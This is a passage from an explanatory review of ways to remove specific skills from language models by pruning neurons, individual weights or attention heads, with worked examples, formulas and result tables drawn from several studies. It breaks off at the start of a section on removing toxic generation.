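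*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more of those parts when the outputs of the removed parts were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with their means. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) treats zero as an arbitrary replacement value and repeats its main experiments with means to check that the results hold.

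When removing a skill, spoofing hurts performance on the retain set. It also lowers the forget score by confusing the model, which makes the removal look more thorough than it is. A developer can permanently fix a neuron at a constant other than zero by multiplying the constant by the neuron's output column and adding the result to the layer's biases. Wang and colleagues did this with their frozen neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots tried it with each attention neuron's mean activation on the retain set, but it worked poorly in early tests, so they went back to zero.

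### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, pruned newer ones, the mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. They scored each feed-forward neuron by

selectivity = (average activation on the target task − average activation on other tasks) / standard deviation over all prompts

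The other tasks were everyday conversation and answering questions about a passage. The comparison for the code models excluded mathematics, and the one for the mathematics models excluded code, because the two skills probably share some mechanisms.

The study is mainly about making models smaller, so most of its cuts remove the neurons the target task needs least. The larger mathematics model solved 94.5% of school word problems when intact, 92.2% after losing about 10% of its neurons, and 57.9% after losing about 35%. The smaller code model's score dropped much faster, from 62.8% to 47.6% after losing about 5% of its neurons. Random cuts did more damage to the target task at every level.

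The reverse pruning experiment, which deleted the neurons that most favoured the target task, is more relevant to removing a skill. On that task, the models were close to failure after losing 5% of their neurons and got nothing right after losing about 10%. Their answers on the other tasks stayed relatively close to those of the intact model, and closer than after the ordinary cuts, which removed neurons that favoured the other tasks and had the opposite effect.

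That is a strong result, but the models lost more than the ability to do mathematics or write code, because they produced repetitive or meaningless text on the target task. A model that had lost only its mathematics should still be able to write a sensible sentence with a wrong answer in it. Siam and colleagues recorded activations only while the models read the prompts, not while they wrote the answers, so their method may find neurons that process any text that looks like a mathematics problem. They also judged the other tasks by how similar the answers were to the original model's, not by whether they were correct.

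Han and colleagues needed to ablate far fewer neurons. Disturbing only the top 0.1% damaged formal reasoning, and the general pattern held for shares between 0.05% and 5%. Their score takes account of each neuron's estimated influence on the answer, while Siam and colleagues use activation alone. This probably explains part of the difference, although the models and tasks also differed. If so, estimating influence is worth the extra computation, because removing fewer neurons is less likely to damage other skills.

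Pruning only a few neurons is unlikely to damage a model much, though, and may not achieve much. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) zeroed between 5 and 40 neurons that responded to demographic details in Llama-3.2-1B, and reports that the model kept 99.5% of its general benchmark scores on average. But 40 neurons are only 0.03% of that model's feed-forward neurons, and deleting 40 random ones would probably have done just as little damage.

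Some neurons that are active on a task also make the model worse at it. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting such neurons from several models raised accuracy, by as much as 10.3% on a sentiment test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while random deletions made almost no difference. Anyone who removes a skill by cutting its most active neurons could therefore delete some that were hindering it. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) sorts neurons into those that help a task and those that hinder it. It also reports that some of the neurons it identified affected all four of its tasks in the same way. With those taken out, the remaining neurons mainly affected their own task. Comparing the lists for several skills and striking out the shared neurons before pruning takes little work, and it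 would spare some of the neurons that other skills rely on.

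## Selecting individual weights

Deleting a neuron deletes all its weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, each neuron has 12,288 weights, in two input rows and one output column of 4,096 each. Any other skill that uses even a few of these weights loses them too. By selecting individual weights, a developer can cut a neuron's connection to one input and keep the rest.

The drawback is that a model can have eight billion weights, too many to ablate one at a time, so the score must be computable for all of them at once. A weight also has no activation of its own. It multiplies its input, so a sensible score takes account of both the weight's value and the input.

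### Weights that matter for mathematics alone

Christ and colleagues call their method MathNeuro. They took its score from Wanda, a technique for shrinking models by deleting their least important weights. For the weight that connects input j to neuron i,

score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of the input across a text (the square root of the sum of its squared values at every token). A small weight with a large input can therefore outrank a large weight that receives almost nothing.

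MathNeuro then has four steps.

1. Run a sample of mathematics problems through the model and add up each weight's scores.
2. Do the same with a sample of other text, such as reading comprehension questions.
3. In each layer, list the top K% of weights for mathematics and the top K% for the other text.
4. Select the weights that are on the first list but not the second.

The last step, called a set difference, is what MathNeuro adds to Wanda. In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and three inputs, whose sizes are 4, 1 and 3 on mathematics and 4, 2 and 1 on reading. K is one third, so each list holds two of the six weights.

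| Weight | Value | Mathematics score | Reading score | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, input 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Neuron 1, input 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | Neither |
| Neuron 1, input 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | Neither |
| Neuron 2, input 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Neuron 2, input 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Reading |
| Neuron 2, input 3 | −2 | 6 | 2 | Mathematics |

MathNeuro would cut only the weight of −2 in neuron 2. Wanda's mathematics ranking would also cut the weight of 2 in neuron 1, which matters just as much for reading. Pruning all of neuron 2 would also remove its weight of 3, which matters mainly for reading.

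A weight's size is the same on both datasets, so only its input can distinguish mathematics from reading. Rearranging the two conditions shows which weights get selected:

mathematics cutoff / input's size on mathematics ≤ |W| < reading cutoff / input's size on reading

Each cutoff is the lowest score on that list. Both cutoffs are 6 in the example, so a weight on input 3 qualifies if its size is at least 2 and less than 6, and no weight on the other two inputs qualifies. In effect, MathNeuro finds the inputs that are relatively more active on mathematics and selects their medium-sized weights. It leaves out the largest ones because the network also uses them for reading.

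Removing only the weights that are on the mathematics list but not the other list probably helps prevent the kind of collapse that Pochinkov and Schoots caused in Llama 2, apparently by deleting a few neurons with enormous activations. Weights attached to such neurons would tend to be on both lists and so be kept. But a weight that barely makes the mathematics list and barely misses the other also counts as a mathematics weight, even if its two scores hardly differ.

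### What pruning these weights did

Christ and colleagues tested five models with roughly one to eight billion weights each: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three Llama models. They chose the weights using 500 samples from each dataset. The mathematics samples came from GSM8K and, in a second set of experiments, from MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. The other samples came from RACE or MMLU. They set the selected weights to zero, tested each model on the same 200 GSM8K problems, and repeated this five times with new samples for choosing the weights. They tried eight values of K, from 0.01% to 15%, and reported the best.

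Performance on GSM8K collapsed in all five models, while RACE and MMLU scores fell about as much as they did under random pruning. Wanda without the filter destroyed mathematical ability too, but also the other skills. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing just the top 0.01% of weights on Wanda's list ruined mathematical ability, presumably because almost every skill depends on those weights. A third method, which selects whole neurons by how specifically they activate, worked in some models but not others.

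The best K was 15% for the smallest Llama and 1% for the largest. At a K of 15%, the filter removed more than four-fifths of the weights on the mathematics list. That left 1.51% of the model to prune when MMLU supplied the other text and 1.84% when RACE did, or around 20 million weights. Raising K doesn't always remove more of the skill, because the second list grows along with the first. In this model, the GSM8K score fell until K reached about 5% and started to recover once K passed 10%.

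The selection was also stable. With at least 100 samples from each dataset, two separate draws produced lists of weights that were about 95% the same. The probe that Cavus and colleagues used to find "hallucination neurons" was much less consistent. MathNeuro could also work from a single mathematics problem and a single piece of other text, but it then did more damage to other skills.

Christ and colleagues have some evidence that the pruned models lost mathematics, and not just the ability to write out connected steps. Weights chosen with GSM8K also turned out to be necessary for three other mathematics tests, one of which, MathQA, is multiple choice. Performance on tests of common sense and general language mostly held up. (On one of these, a dialogue test, no method did any damage, probably because the models had been guessing all along.)

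The paper also includes some of the model's answers. When asked how much more money Betty needs for a wallet, the pruned Llama 3.2 1B repeated that her grandparents gave her $15 as a gift until it reached the length limit. When asked to diagnose a patient, the same pruned model chose the right answer and explained it in a coherent paragraph, so it could still write connected sentences about something other than mathematics. But a few answers are weak evidence, and none of the other tests required long reasoning about a subject other than mathematics.

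### The filter protects only what it has seen

None of these tests involved programming, which is the skill most likely to share weights with mathematics. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) used MathNeuro's set difference to remove coding instead of mathematics, but they scored the weights differently. They multiplied each weight's value by the slope of the model's loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. This score takes more computation than Wanda's, but it accounts for whether the weight's contribution affects the output.

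The coding list used ten programming languages, and the general list used Wikipedia articles in six human languages. The models were then tested on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The control was to remove an equal number of other weights, with a similar spread of sizes, from the same matrices. This is a better control than removing random weights, because high-scoring weights tend to be large. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with K at 0.5%.

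| Weights removed | HumanEval (coding) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HellaSwag (common sense) | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 81.5% | 78.6% | 8.29 |
| Selected for coding | 0.0% | 18.0% | 68.4% | 15.25 |
| Matched control | 59.8% | 74.5% | 77.8% | 9.43 |

The choice of weights matters, since the control did little harm to coding. Python wasn't among the ten languages used for the selection, so the cut removed something that programming languages share. But it also removed most of the model's ability to do school mathematics and nearly doubled its perplexity. Kum and colleagues describe the selected weights as biased towards code rather than exclusive to it. Coding and mathematics overlapped less in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where coding also fell to zero but the GSM8K score fell only from 68.5% to 55.5%.

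The filter probably explains the loss of mathematical ability. Wikipedia articles contain few calculations, so weights used for both coding and mathematics were unlikely to be on the general list. Subtracting a list for each skill worth keeping would help, but it would not protect skills without a list.

Many skills can depend on the same tiny set of weights. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identified very sparse patterns of weights that affect theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Changing these weights also impaired the models' general understanding of language, apparently by disrupting how some models encode word positions.

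### Strengthening weights as a check

Almost any large change can make a model worse at mathematics, but few make it better, so Christ and colleagues also multiplied the weights MathNeuro selected by 1.1 in the four smaller models and by 1.01 in the largest. GSM8K scores rose by three to six percentage points, and RACE and MMLU scores barely changed. MATH scores rose by 5 to 35% of their original values.

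Strengthening the selected weights is a good idea, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for pruning. On 200 problems, a gain of three to six points is only six to twelve more correct answers. Christ and colleagues also reported the best result from several values of K and several multipliers, which will make the gains look somewhat larger than they are. Strengthening random weights helped some models too. The strengthened weights were usually not the same set as the pruned ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, for example, the best K was 15% for pruning and 5% for strengthening.

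A genuine gain from strengthening a set of weights shows that they influence the skill, but not that they carry it out. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) used one set of problems to choose up to three attention heads, set those heads' outputs to zero, and tested the model on different problems. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task. In SmolLM3, arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%, so the removed heads had been interfering with arithmetic. Strengthening a set of weights might similarly help by counteracting some interference.

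### Sparse but spread out

MathNeuro selected roughly the same number of weights in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, and Christ and colleagues conclude that models distribute mathematics throughout their weights rather than concentrating it in a few layers. That may be right, but MathNeuro takes the top K% of weights within each layer, which makes an even spread likely. A layer that contributed nothing to mathematics would still supply its full quota to the list of mathematics weights, and only the filter could reduce that number. Ranking all the weights together, as Kum and colleagues did, would be a fairer test of where the mathematics weights are.

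The skill is localized in that it depends on a small share of the weights, but those weights are spread through every layer. There are around 20 million of them, enough to connect to a great many neurons, and each of those neurons keeps most of its other connections when the weights are removed. The spread hardly affects removal, because a computer can zero scattered weights as easily as adjacent ones. But a scientist learns little about how a model does mathematics from a list of 20 million numbers.

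The list of coding weights may not be unique either. Kum and colleagues altered their models by storing the weights less precisely, pruning 30% of them, or fine-tuning with a less resource-intensive method, and then selected the coding weights again. The new list typically contained only about 60% of the old one, compared with at least 92.7% when they changed only the text samples. But removing the weights on the old list from the altered models reduced coding performance to zero or close to it in nearly every case. Removing only the weights common to both lists usually did more damage than removing those unique to either list, but it reduced performance to zero in just 4 of 21 cases. The most likely explanation is that many weights contribute to coding and removing any of several overlapping sets is enough to break it.

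### Skills added by fine-tuning

Much smaller sets of weights can account for a skill that a model acquired in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. They then transplanted a few of the changed weights into the original model, which they call grafting:

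grafted weight = m × fine-tuned value + (1 − m) × original value

The mask m is one for each transplanted weight and zero for every other weight. The search for m starts with the weights that changed most, then adjusts the mask to reduce the error on the task, much as Csordás and colleagues learned their masks. Without this adjustment, small grafts did considerably worse.

Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task with the larger training sets. On film reviews, the grafted model scored 92.4% and the fine-tuned one 92.3%. On judging whether a sentence answers a question, they scored 84.7% and 88.0%. Guessing would score 50% on that task, so the graft preserved about 91% of the fine-tuned model's gain over guessing. For most tasks, the weights were mostly in the middle layers, which a method with a fixed quota for each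 layer could not have shown.

These 8,500 weights can't classify a review by themselves. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their original values, the model failed even if they kept 90% of its weights. The graft holds only the changes that adapt a model already capable in English to a particular task. Wang and colleagues found that single neurons in the same model could classify most film reviews without fine-tuning, so there may not have been much to add.

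Fine-tuned skills are easier to find and remove than skills learned in pre-training. The developer has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and can see exactly which weights changed and restore their old values. No such copy exists for a skill like arithmetic that was learned in pre-training. The model learned it gradually alongside everything else, other skills may now rely on the same weights, and zero is only a guess at what a weight would have been without it.

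Grafting also tests whether the weights are sufficient for the skill, while removal requires them to be necessary. Fine-tuning changed millions of other weights, and some of those might preserve the skill even after a developer restored the 8,500 to their earlier values. Restoring every weight would avoid this problem but also undo anything else the model learned from fine-tuning.

Localization is more useful when a developer has added several skills at once and wants to drop one. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eight datasets together and learned a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped very little, and each graft helped mainly with its own task and similar ones. Grafting the weights for a chosen group of tasks preserved around 70% of the improvement on that group, or around 80% after ten further training steps, and did little for unrelated tasks. A developer can therefore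 leave a skill out, but the remaining skills lose a noticeable part of their improvement.

The result also depends on the fine-tuning method. Panigrahi and colleagues mostly used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a common alternative that adjusts the step size for each weight, they found no small graft that worked for a single task unless they penalised changes to the weights during training. A developer who expects to remove a skill later could add that penalty from the start.

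## Finding and removing attention heads

An attention head is a much larger unit than a neuron or a single weight, so removing one is less precise. But Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 heads, so a researcher can ablate each one and measure the damage instead of guessing from activations.

Networks can lose many of their attention heads and still perform well. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from a translation model and from BERT, an early language model. When they removed one head at a time from the 96 in one part of the translation model, only eight of the removals significantly changed translation quality, and four of those improved it. They then removed heads from across each network, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance noticeably dropped, but after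 that it fell sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further with another translation model. They removed 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a 100-point score for how closely a translation matches a human one. But they kept training that part of the network as they pruned it, so the remaining heads could learn to do some of what the removed heads had done. Michel and colleagues changed nothing else when they removed heads. The last heads to be pruned tended to have recognisable functions, such as attending to the next word or linking a verb to its object. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simplified model of attention, which needed only about one head for each hidden feature of its data.

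These experiments measured how many heads a network can lose and still do the same job. To remove a skill, a developer needs heads that matter for one job and not for others. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, looked for such heads in grammar. A head's Shapley value is its average contribution to accuracy over many sets of other heads:

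Shapley value of head h = average of (accuracy with set A and h switched on − accuracy with only set A switched on)

Unlike ablating one head at a time, this gives some credit to a head that matters only when another is missing. Calculating the credit exactly would require testing every combination of heads, so they estimated it from random samples.

They did this in BERT and RoBERTa, which have 144 heads each, for 67 grammatical constructions. One is the rule that makes "Many girls insulted themselves" correct and "Many girls insulted herself" wrong. They sorted the constructions into ten clusters according to which heads mattered for them, and six clusters largely matched between the two models. They then ablated the ten most important heads for each construction in BERT and tested the model on the other constructions. In three of the six matching clusters, performance fell significantly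 more on constructions in the same cluster than on those outside it. Some grammatical rules therefore seem to depend on their own heads, but the separation is far from complete. One BERT cluster contained 25 of the 67 constructions, from nine different areas of grammar.

### Searching by ablating random groups

Bair and colleagues looked for heads that matter for broader skills. The obvious method is a greedy search, which ablates each head in turn, removes the one whose ablation hurts performance most, and repeats with the remaining heads. Finding five heads among 1,024 takes about 5,120 evaluations of the model. If each evaluation uses 100 problems, the model has to answer more than half a million.

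Their alternative borrows from compressed sensing, a set of techniques for reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its values are zero. Each run ablates a random group of heads and records the accuracy. A method called the Lasso then estimates every head's contribution by choosing the values x that minimise

(1/2M) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ rᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ × Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Here M is the number of runs, yᵢ is the accuracy in run i, and b is the estimated accuracy of the intact model. The indicator rᵢⱼ is 1 if run i ablates head j and 0 if it doesn't, and xⱼ is the estimated change in accuracy from ablating head j. The first term fits the estimates to the measured accuracies. The second term pushes most of the xⱼ to zero, and λ sets its strength. The heads to remove are the five with the most negative xⱼ.

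The method assumes that only a few heads matter much for the skill (sparsity) and that the damage from ablating several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone (additivity). Here is an invented example with eight heads, in which the intact model scores 80%.

| Run | Heads ablated | Score if only head 3 matters | Score if heads 3 and 4 can replace each other |
|---|---|---|---|
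| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 40% | 80% |

In the first case, head 3 is the only one ablated in runs 1 and 3 but not in run 2, so losing it can explain all three scores. Heads 4 and 7 could also explain them if each were worth 40 points, but those values add up to 80, and the Lasso penalizes larger totals. It therefore picks out head 3 after three runs instead of eight.

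The second case breaks the additivity assumption, because the model fails only when it loses both heads. The Lasso would attribute the 40-point loss to head 4, the only head ablated in run 1 and no other run, even though ablating head 4 alone would do no damage.

Real heads do interact. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites research in which a head's effect depends on its context, and heads can help or interfere with each other. Bair and colleagues treat such interactions as noise and claim only that the effects of the few most important heads approximately add up. They compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions between heads. ProxySPEX lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points after 500 evaluations, and their method lowered it by 41.1 after 300. Ignoring interactions therefore made little difference here, although the computing budget restricted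 ProxySPEX to three layers and far fewer evaluations than its developers had used.

### How well the quick search does

The table compares the methods on Llama-3.1-8B by the number of points lost after ablating the five heads each method chose. The last column shows the average of three repeats of the random-group search.

| Skill | Greedy, 5,120 evaluations | Each head once, 1,024 evaluations | Random groups, 100 or 200 evaluations | Random groups, average of repeats |
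|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 11.7 |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 | 80.0 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 | 18.3 |

Testing random groups of heads finds those whose removal does damage, and it takes very little compute. However, Bair and colleagues chose results for the comparison that are better than their averages, especially for rhyming, where the average loss is less than a third of the loss from greedy search.

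The evaluation counts also exclude tuning. The method has two settings, the number of runs and the share of heads ablated in each run, and the paper recommends trying three values of each. Trying all nine combinations would take 1,800 evaluations, more than ablating every head once. A researcher could reduce this number by reusing runs or keeping the settings from a similar model, so the method is still attractive for large models, but a first search may not take 50 times fewer evaluations.

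Different searches often return different heads. For mathematics, searches with 100 evaluations found on average only a third of the top five heads identified by ablating each head once, and those with 300 found about half. Bair and colleagues explain that only two heads have large effects, so the other three places go to heads whose small effects are hard to rank. The search design probably contributes too, because 100 evaluations that each ablate 2% of the heads test any one head only about twice, each time along with some 20 others.

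### Mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming

They applied the search to three Llama and three Qwen 2.5 models. They tested mathematics with GSM8K, code with MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and other skills with two tests of their own. The swearing test counts the swear words a model produces in answer to 12 requests, such as one asking which words to filter from a website, and scales the count so that the intact model scores 100. Each cell below gives the average number of points lost after ablating five heads, then the intact score, then the share of that score lost.

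| Model | Mathematics | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 of 32.9 (69%) | 6.9 of 32.2 (21%) | 73.0 of 100 (73%) | 32.7 of 41.6 (79%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 of 65.7 (62%) | 10.4 of 46.2 (23%) | 36.0 of 100 (36%) | 20.1 of 67.3 (30%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 of 78.5 (52%) | 11.7 of 58.4 (20%) | 80.0 of 100 (80%) | 18.3 of 65.5 (28%) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 of 63.5 (50%) | 49.0 of 53.6 (91%) | 21.8 of 100 (22%) | 17.4 of 29.2 (60%) |
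| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 of 82.6 (73%) | 34.9 of 37.6 (93%) | 61.2 of 100 (61%) | 27.7 of 38.9 (71%) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 of 45.8 (51%) | 36.0 of 36.0 (100%) | 32.6 of 100 (33%) | 30.1 of 56.6 (53%) |

The average score on four general tests fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP, so the choice of heads matters. Li and Janson found that zeroing can greatly exaggerate a head's importance. That seems not to have happened here, because replacing the selected heads' outputs with their averages lowered the mathematics score by 36.3 points, nearly as much as the 40.6 points lost by zeroing them.

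Removing five heads eliminated nearly all of Qwen's ability to solve MBPP coding problems but only about a fifth of Llama's, so a developer can't assume that a cut that works in one model will work in another of similar size. The swearing results are the least reliable because they come from 12 requests, six of which the team also used to choose the heads, and in two of the models they varied by about 30 points between repeats. A model that had started refusing such requests would also score low, even if it still knew the swear words.

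There is good evidence that the heads found for mathematics aren't tied to one test. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads chosen on GSM8K's word problems lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of bare calculations, from 85.3% to 25.1%. Removing the heads chosen on Arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2 points. But in the smallest Llama, removing the GSM8K heads cut accuracy on word problems from 32.9% to 10.1% and barely affected Arithmetic, which went from 51.7% to 49.7%. Those heads must do something other than calculation that word problems need, perhaps reading the question or setting out the steps.

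### Two heads that fetch the numbers

Most of the damage to Llama-3.1-8B's mathematical ability comes from ablating two heads in neighbouring layers near the middle of the network. Ablating these two alone lowered the model's GSM8K score by about 35 points. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work on arithmetic had already identified both heads. That work found that one tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second.

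This helps explain why the heads are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient for it. If they fetch the numbers, other parts of the network must do the calculation. It also makes cutting the heads a less attractive way to remove the skill permanently, because the parts that calculate may remain intact and further training might only need to get another head to fetch the numbers. Bair and colleagues didn't test how quickly the skill returns.

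The paper describes diminishing returns from ablating more heads, but the results for Llama-3.1-8B only partly fit that pattern. In one search, ablating the first head lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points, and ablating the next four lowered it by a further 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points. If the effects were additive and the ranking correct, each drop should have been smaller than the one before. Either the search ranked the minor heads badly or the later ones mattered more once the earlier ones had been removed.

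### Heads that almost everything needs

Removing some of the most damaging heads harms many skills at once. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads and found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. A model without one of these heads often stops producing sensible output. With one ablated, Llama-3.1-8B often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K and answered every MBPP problem with the same function for testing whether a number is prime. Another head directs nearly all its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which may help other heads ignore irrelevant text.

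The researchers removed universal heads from their lists before testing the specificity of the rest. This was sensible, but it is part of the reason the losses on general tests were small. A developer using the method would need to do the same, with a retain set broad enough to reveal which heads are universal. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B without one head in its second layer.

| Test | Intact | One head ablated |
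|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 78.5% | 1.3% |
| Arithmetic | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| HumanEval (code) | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.3% | 31.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.0% | 67.8% |

Along with its mathematics, the model lost most of its common sense, as measured by HellaSwag. Anyone who checked for collateral damage only with MMLU would have missed this and concluded that this head was an almost perfect target for removing mathematics.

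### Do larger models localize skills more?

Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models concentrate their skills in fewer heads, but their results don't support this as a general rule. In the Qwen models, the loss on mathematics rose from 31.7 points at 3 billion weights to 60.5 at 7 billion, then fell to 23.3 at 14 billion. In the Llama models, the share of mathematical ability lost and the loss on rhyming both fell steadily as size increased. The share of coding ability lost did rise with size in Qwen, but it started at 91%, so it had little room to grow.

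Their conclusion has some support, because five heads are about 1% of the heads in the smallest Llama but only 0.26% of those in the largest Qwen. A large model that loses the same share of a skill has therefore concentrated it in a smaller fraction of its heads. But the comparison is noisy, and the largest Qwen scored far below the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K even before any heads were removed, so something besides mathematical ability probably affected its results. Six models from two families are too few to settle the question, especially as the same method caused only small losses on tests of hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B.

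### When removing heads improves performance

Michel and colleagues noticed that some translations improved without certain heads. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately searched for such heads in three models with about three billion weights each. They first ablated each head separately and selected the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried removing every pair and group of three among those ten, chose the best combination, and measured its effect on new problems.

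SmolLM3's gain of 13.1 points in arithmetic was the largest of the 12. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 68.0% to 74.3% in arithmetic and from 47.8% to 53.0% on MBPP. Most of the other gains were about one to three points, and some are too small to trust individually. For example, a gain of 1.6 points on the 500 MBPP problems is only eight more correct answers. But 12 gains out of 12 would be very unlikely if the removals had no real effect, so the improvement seems real in these models.

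Deleting part of a trained network can make it more accurate, even though training already aims to make it as accurate as possible. Nguyen and colleagues prove this for a tiny attention model with three heads and two tasks. The inputs U, V and W are each 1 or −1.

- In task A, the model sees U and V, and the right answer is bV. It should ignore U.
- In task B, the model sees U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW.

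The model has to multiply U by the same number in both tasks. The correct number is 0 for task A and a for task B, so training converges to a/2, which minimises the combined error. If a is 2, the model multiplies U by 1, and its average squared error is 1 on each task.

They then prove that training from small random weights concentrates each input's contribution almost entirely in one head. Each of the three heads is equally likely to carry each input. The head that carries U therefore has a 2/3 chance of not carrying V and the same chance of not carrying W, so the chance that it carries neither is 4/9. In that case, removing the head sets the multiplier of U to zero. The error on task A falls from 1 to 0, but the error on task B rises from 1 to 4, which doubles the total error.

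The proof shows that a gain on one task is compatible with successful training. It depends on a model much simpler than a transformer, one in which the inputs never interact, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it explains their gains in real language models. It also predicts that the heads whose removal helps arithmetic should matter for something else. This would be easy to test, but their experiments measured each removal only on the task it was meant to improve.

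### Reading an ablation as a net effect

Removing a head can improve a model's score, so the drop in score after an ablation measures what the head contributes minus the harm it does. A head that helps with half the problems and hinders the other half will appear to do nothing. Michel and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating each head's effect on every example separately, then ranking heads by the average size of these effects, ignoring their signs. Someone removing a skill should similarly count how many answers change from right to wrong and how many change from wrong to right, as well as measuring the overall score.

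The same problem affects the retain set. If ablating a head raises scores on three retained skills by two points each and lowers the score on a fourth by six, the average won't change, which is another reason to score each skill separately.

It also matters for checking whether a skill has gone. A low forget score could mean that other heads are now interfering with a skill that the model still partly has. The search that Nguyen and colleagues used needs no training and only a few hundred evaluations of a model this size, so a developer could run it on the edited model to look for heads whose removal brings the skill back. Finding any would show that the skill had not gone, but finding none would be only weak evidence that it had, since the search considers just ten heads and combinations of up to three.

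### Heads or feed-forward neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots found feed-forward neurons a better target than attention neurons in three of the four models they compared, and whole heads a worse target than either. Bair and colleagues report that skills are localized "to sparse sets of attention heads rather than individual neurons". The experiments were very different, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict.

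| | Pochinkov and Schoots | Bair and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the comparison | OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, up to 1.4 billion weights | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, 1 to 14 billion weights |
| Skill | Code | Mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming |
| Test of the skill | Predicting the next token | Solving whole problems or producing suitable words |
| Test of what remains | Predicting the next token of general text | Four tests with a choice of answers |
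| How they chose units | Activation on the skill compared with other text | Damage to the skill when ablated |
| Size of the cut | 2% of units at a time, up to all of them | Five heads |

The difference in tests could account for much of the disagreement. A program usually fails if one important token is wrong, so a small loss of accuracy per token can greatly reduce how often a model writes a working program. Suppose a program has 40 tokens that must all be right. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time will write the whole program correctly 67% of the time. If ablation lowers the accuracy per token to 95%, the success rate falls to 13%. Removing five heads could therefore greatly lower a model's score on MBPP while having little effect on the measure that Pochinkov and Schoots used.

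Whole heads may also have done poorly for Pochinkov and Schoots because activations are a poor way to choose them. A head that fetches numbers or variable names may be active on all kinds of text, so a ratio of activations would give it a low score no matter how important it was for code. The result probably also depends on the type of model, since Pythia was the exception among the four, and Pochinkov and Schoots warn that the task could matter too.

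Bair and colleagues showed that a few heads can be necessary for a skill, but they did not ablate feed-forward neurons for comparison, so their results don't show that heads are a better target. Deleting feed-forward neurons can also disable skills in recent models. When Siam and colleagues deleted 5% of these neurons from the mathematics and code versions of Qwen2.5, each model came close to failing at its own subject. A skill that needs heads to gather information and feed-forward neurons to process it will fail if either is missing.

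A fair comparison would cut attention heads from one copy of a model and feed-forward neurons from another, choosing both by the damage their ablation does and removing the same number of weights from each copy. In Llama-3.1-8B, five heads have about 5.2 million weights, not counting those shared with other heads, which is as many as about 427 feed-forward neurons. The experimenter would then compare how much of the skill each copy lost at the same level of collateral damage, using both next-token accuracy and whole problems. Briefly retraining both copies would also test whether cutting the heads had left more of the skill behind than cutting the neurons.

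## Removing toxic generation: neurons and connections compared

Researchers have tried to stop language models from producing toxic text (insults, threats, slurs and obscenity) by cutting connections, silencing neurons and turning down whole layers. Few targets have been tested with so many kinds of unit, so toxic text is a good case for comparing them. It is also something developers want to remove, whereas arithmetic and coding are mostly stand-ins for such targets.

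### Measuring toxicity

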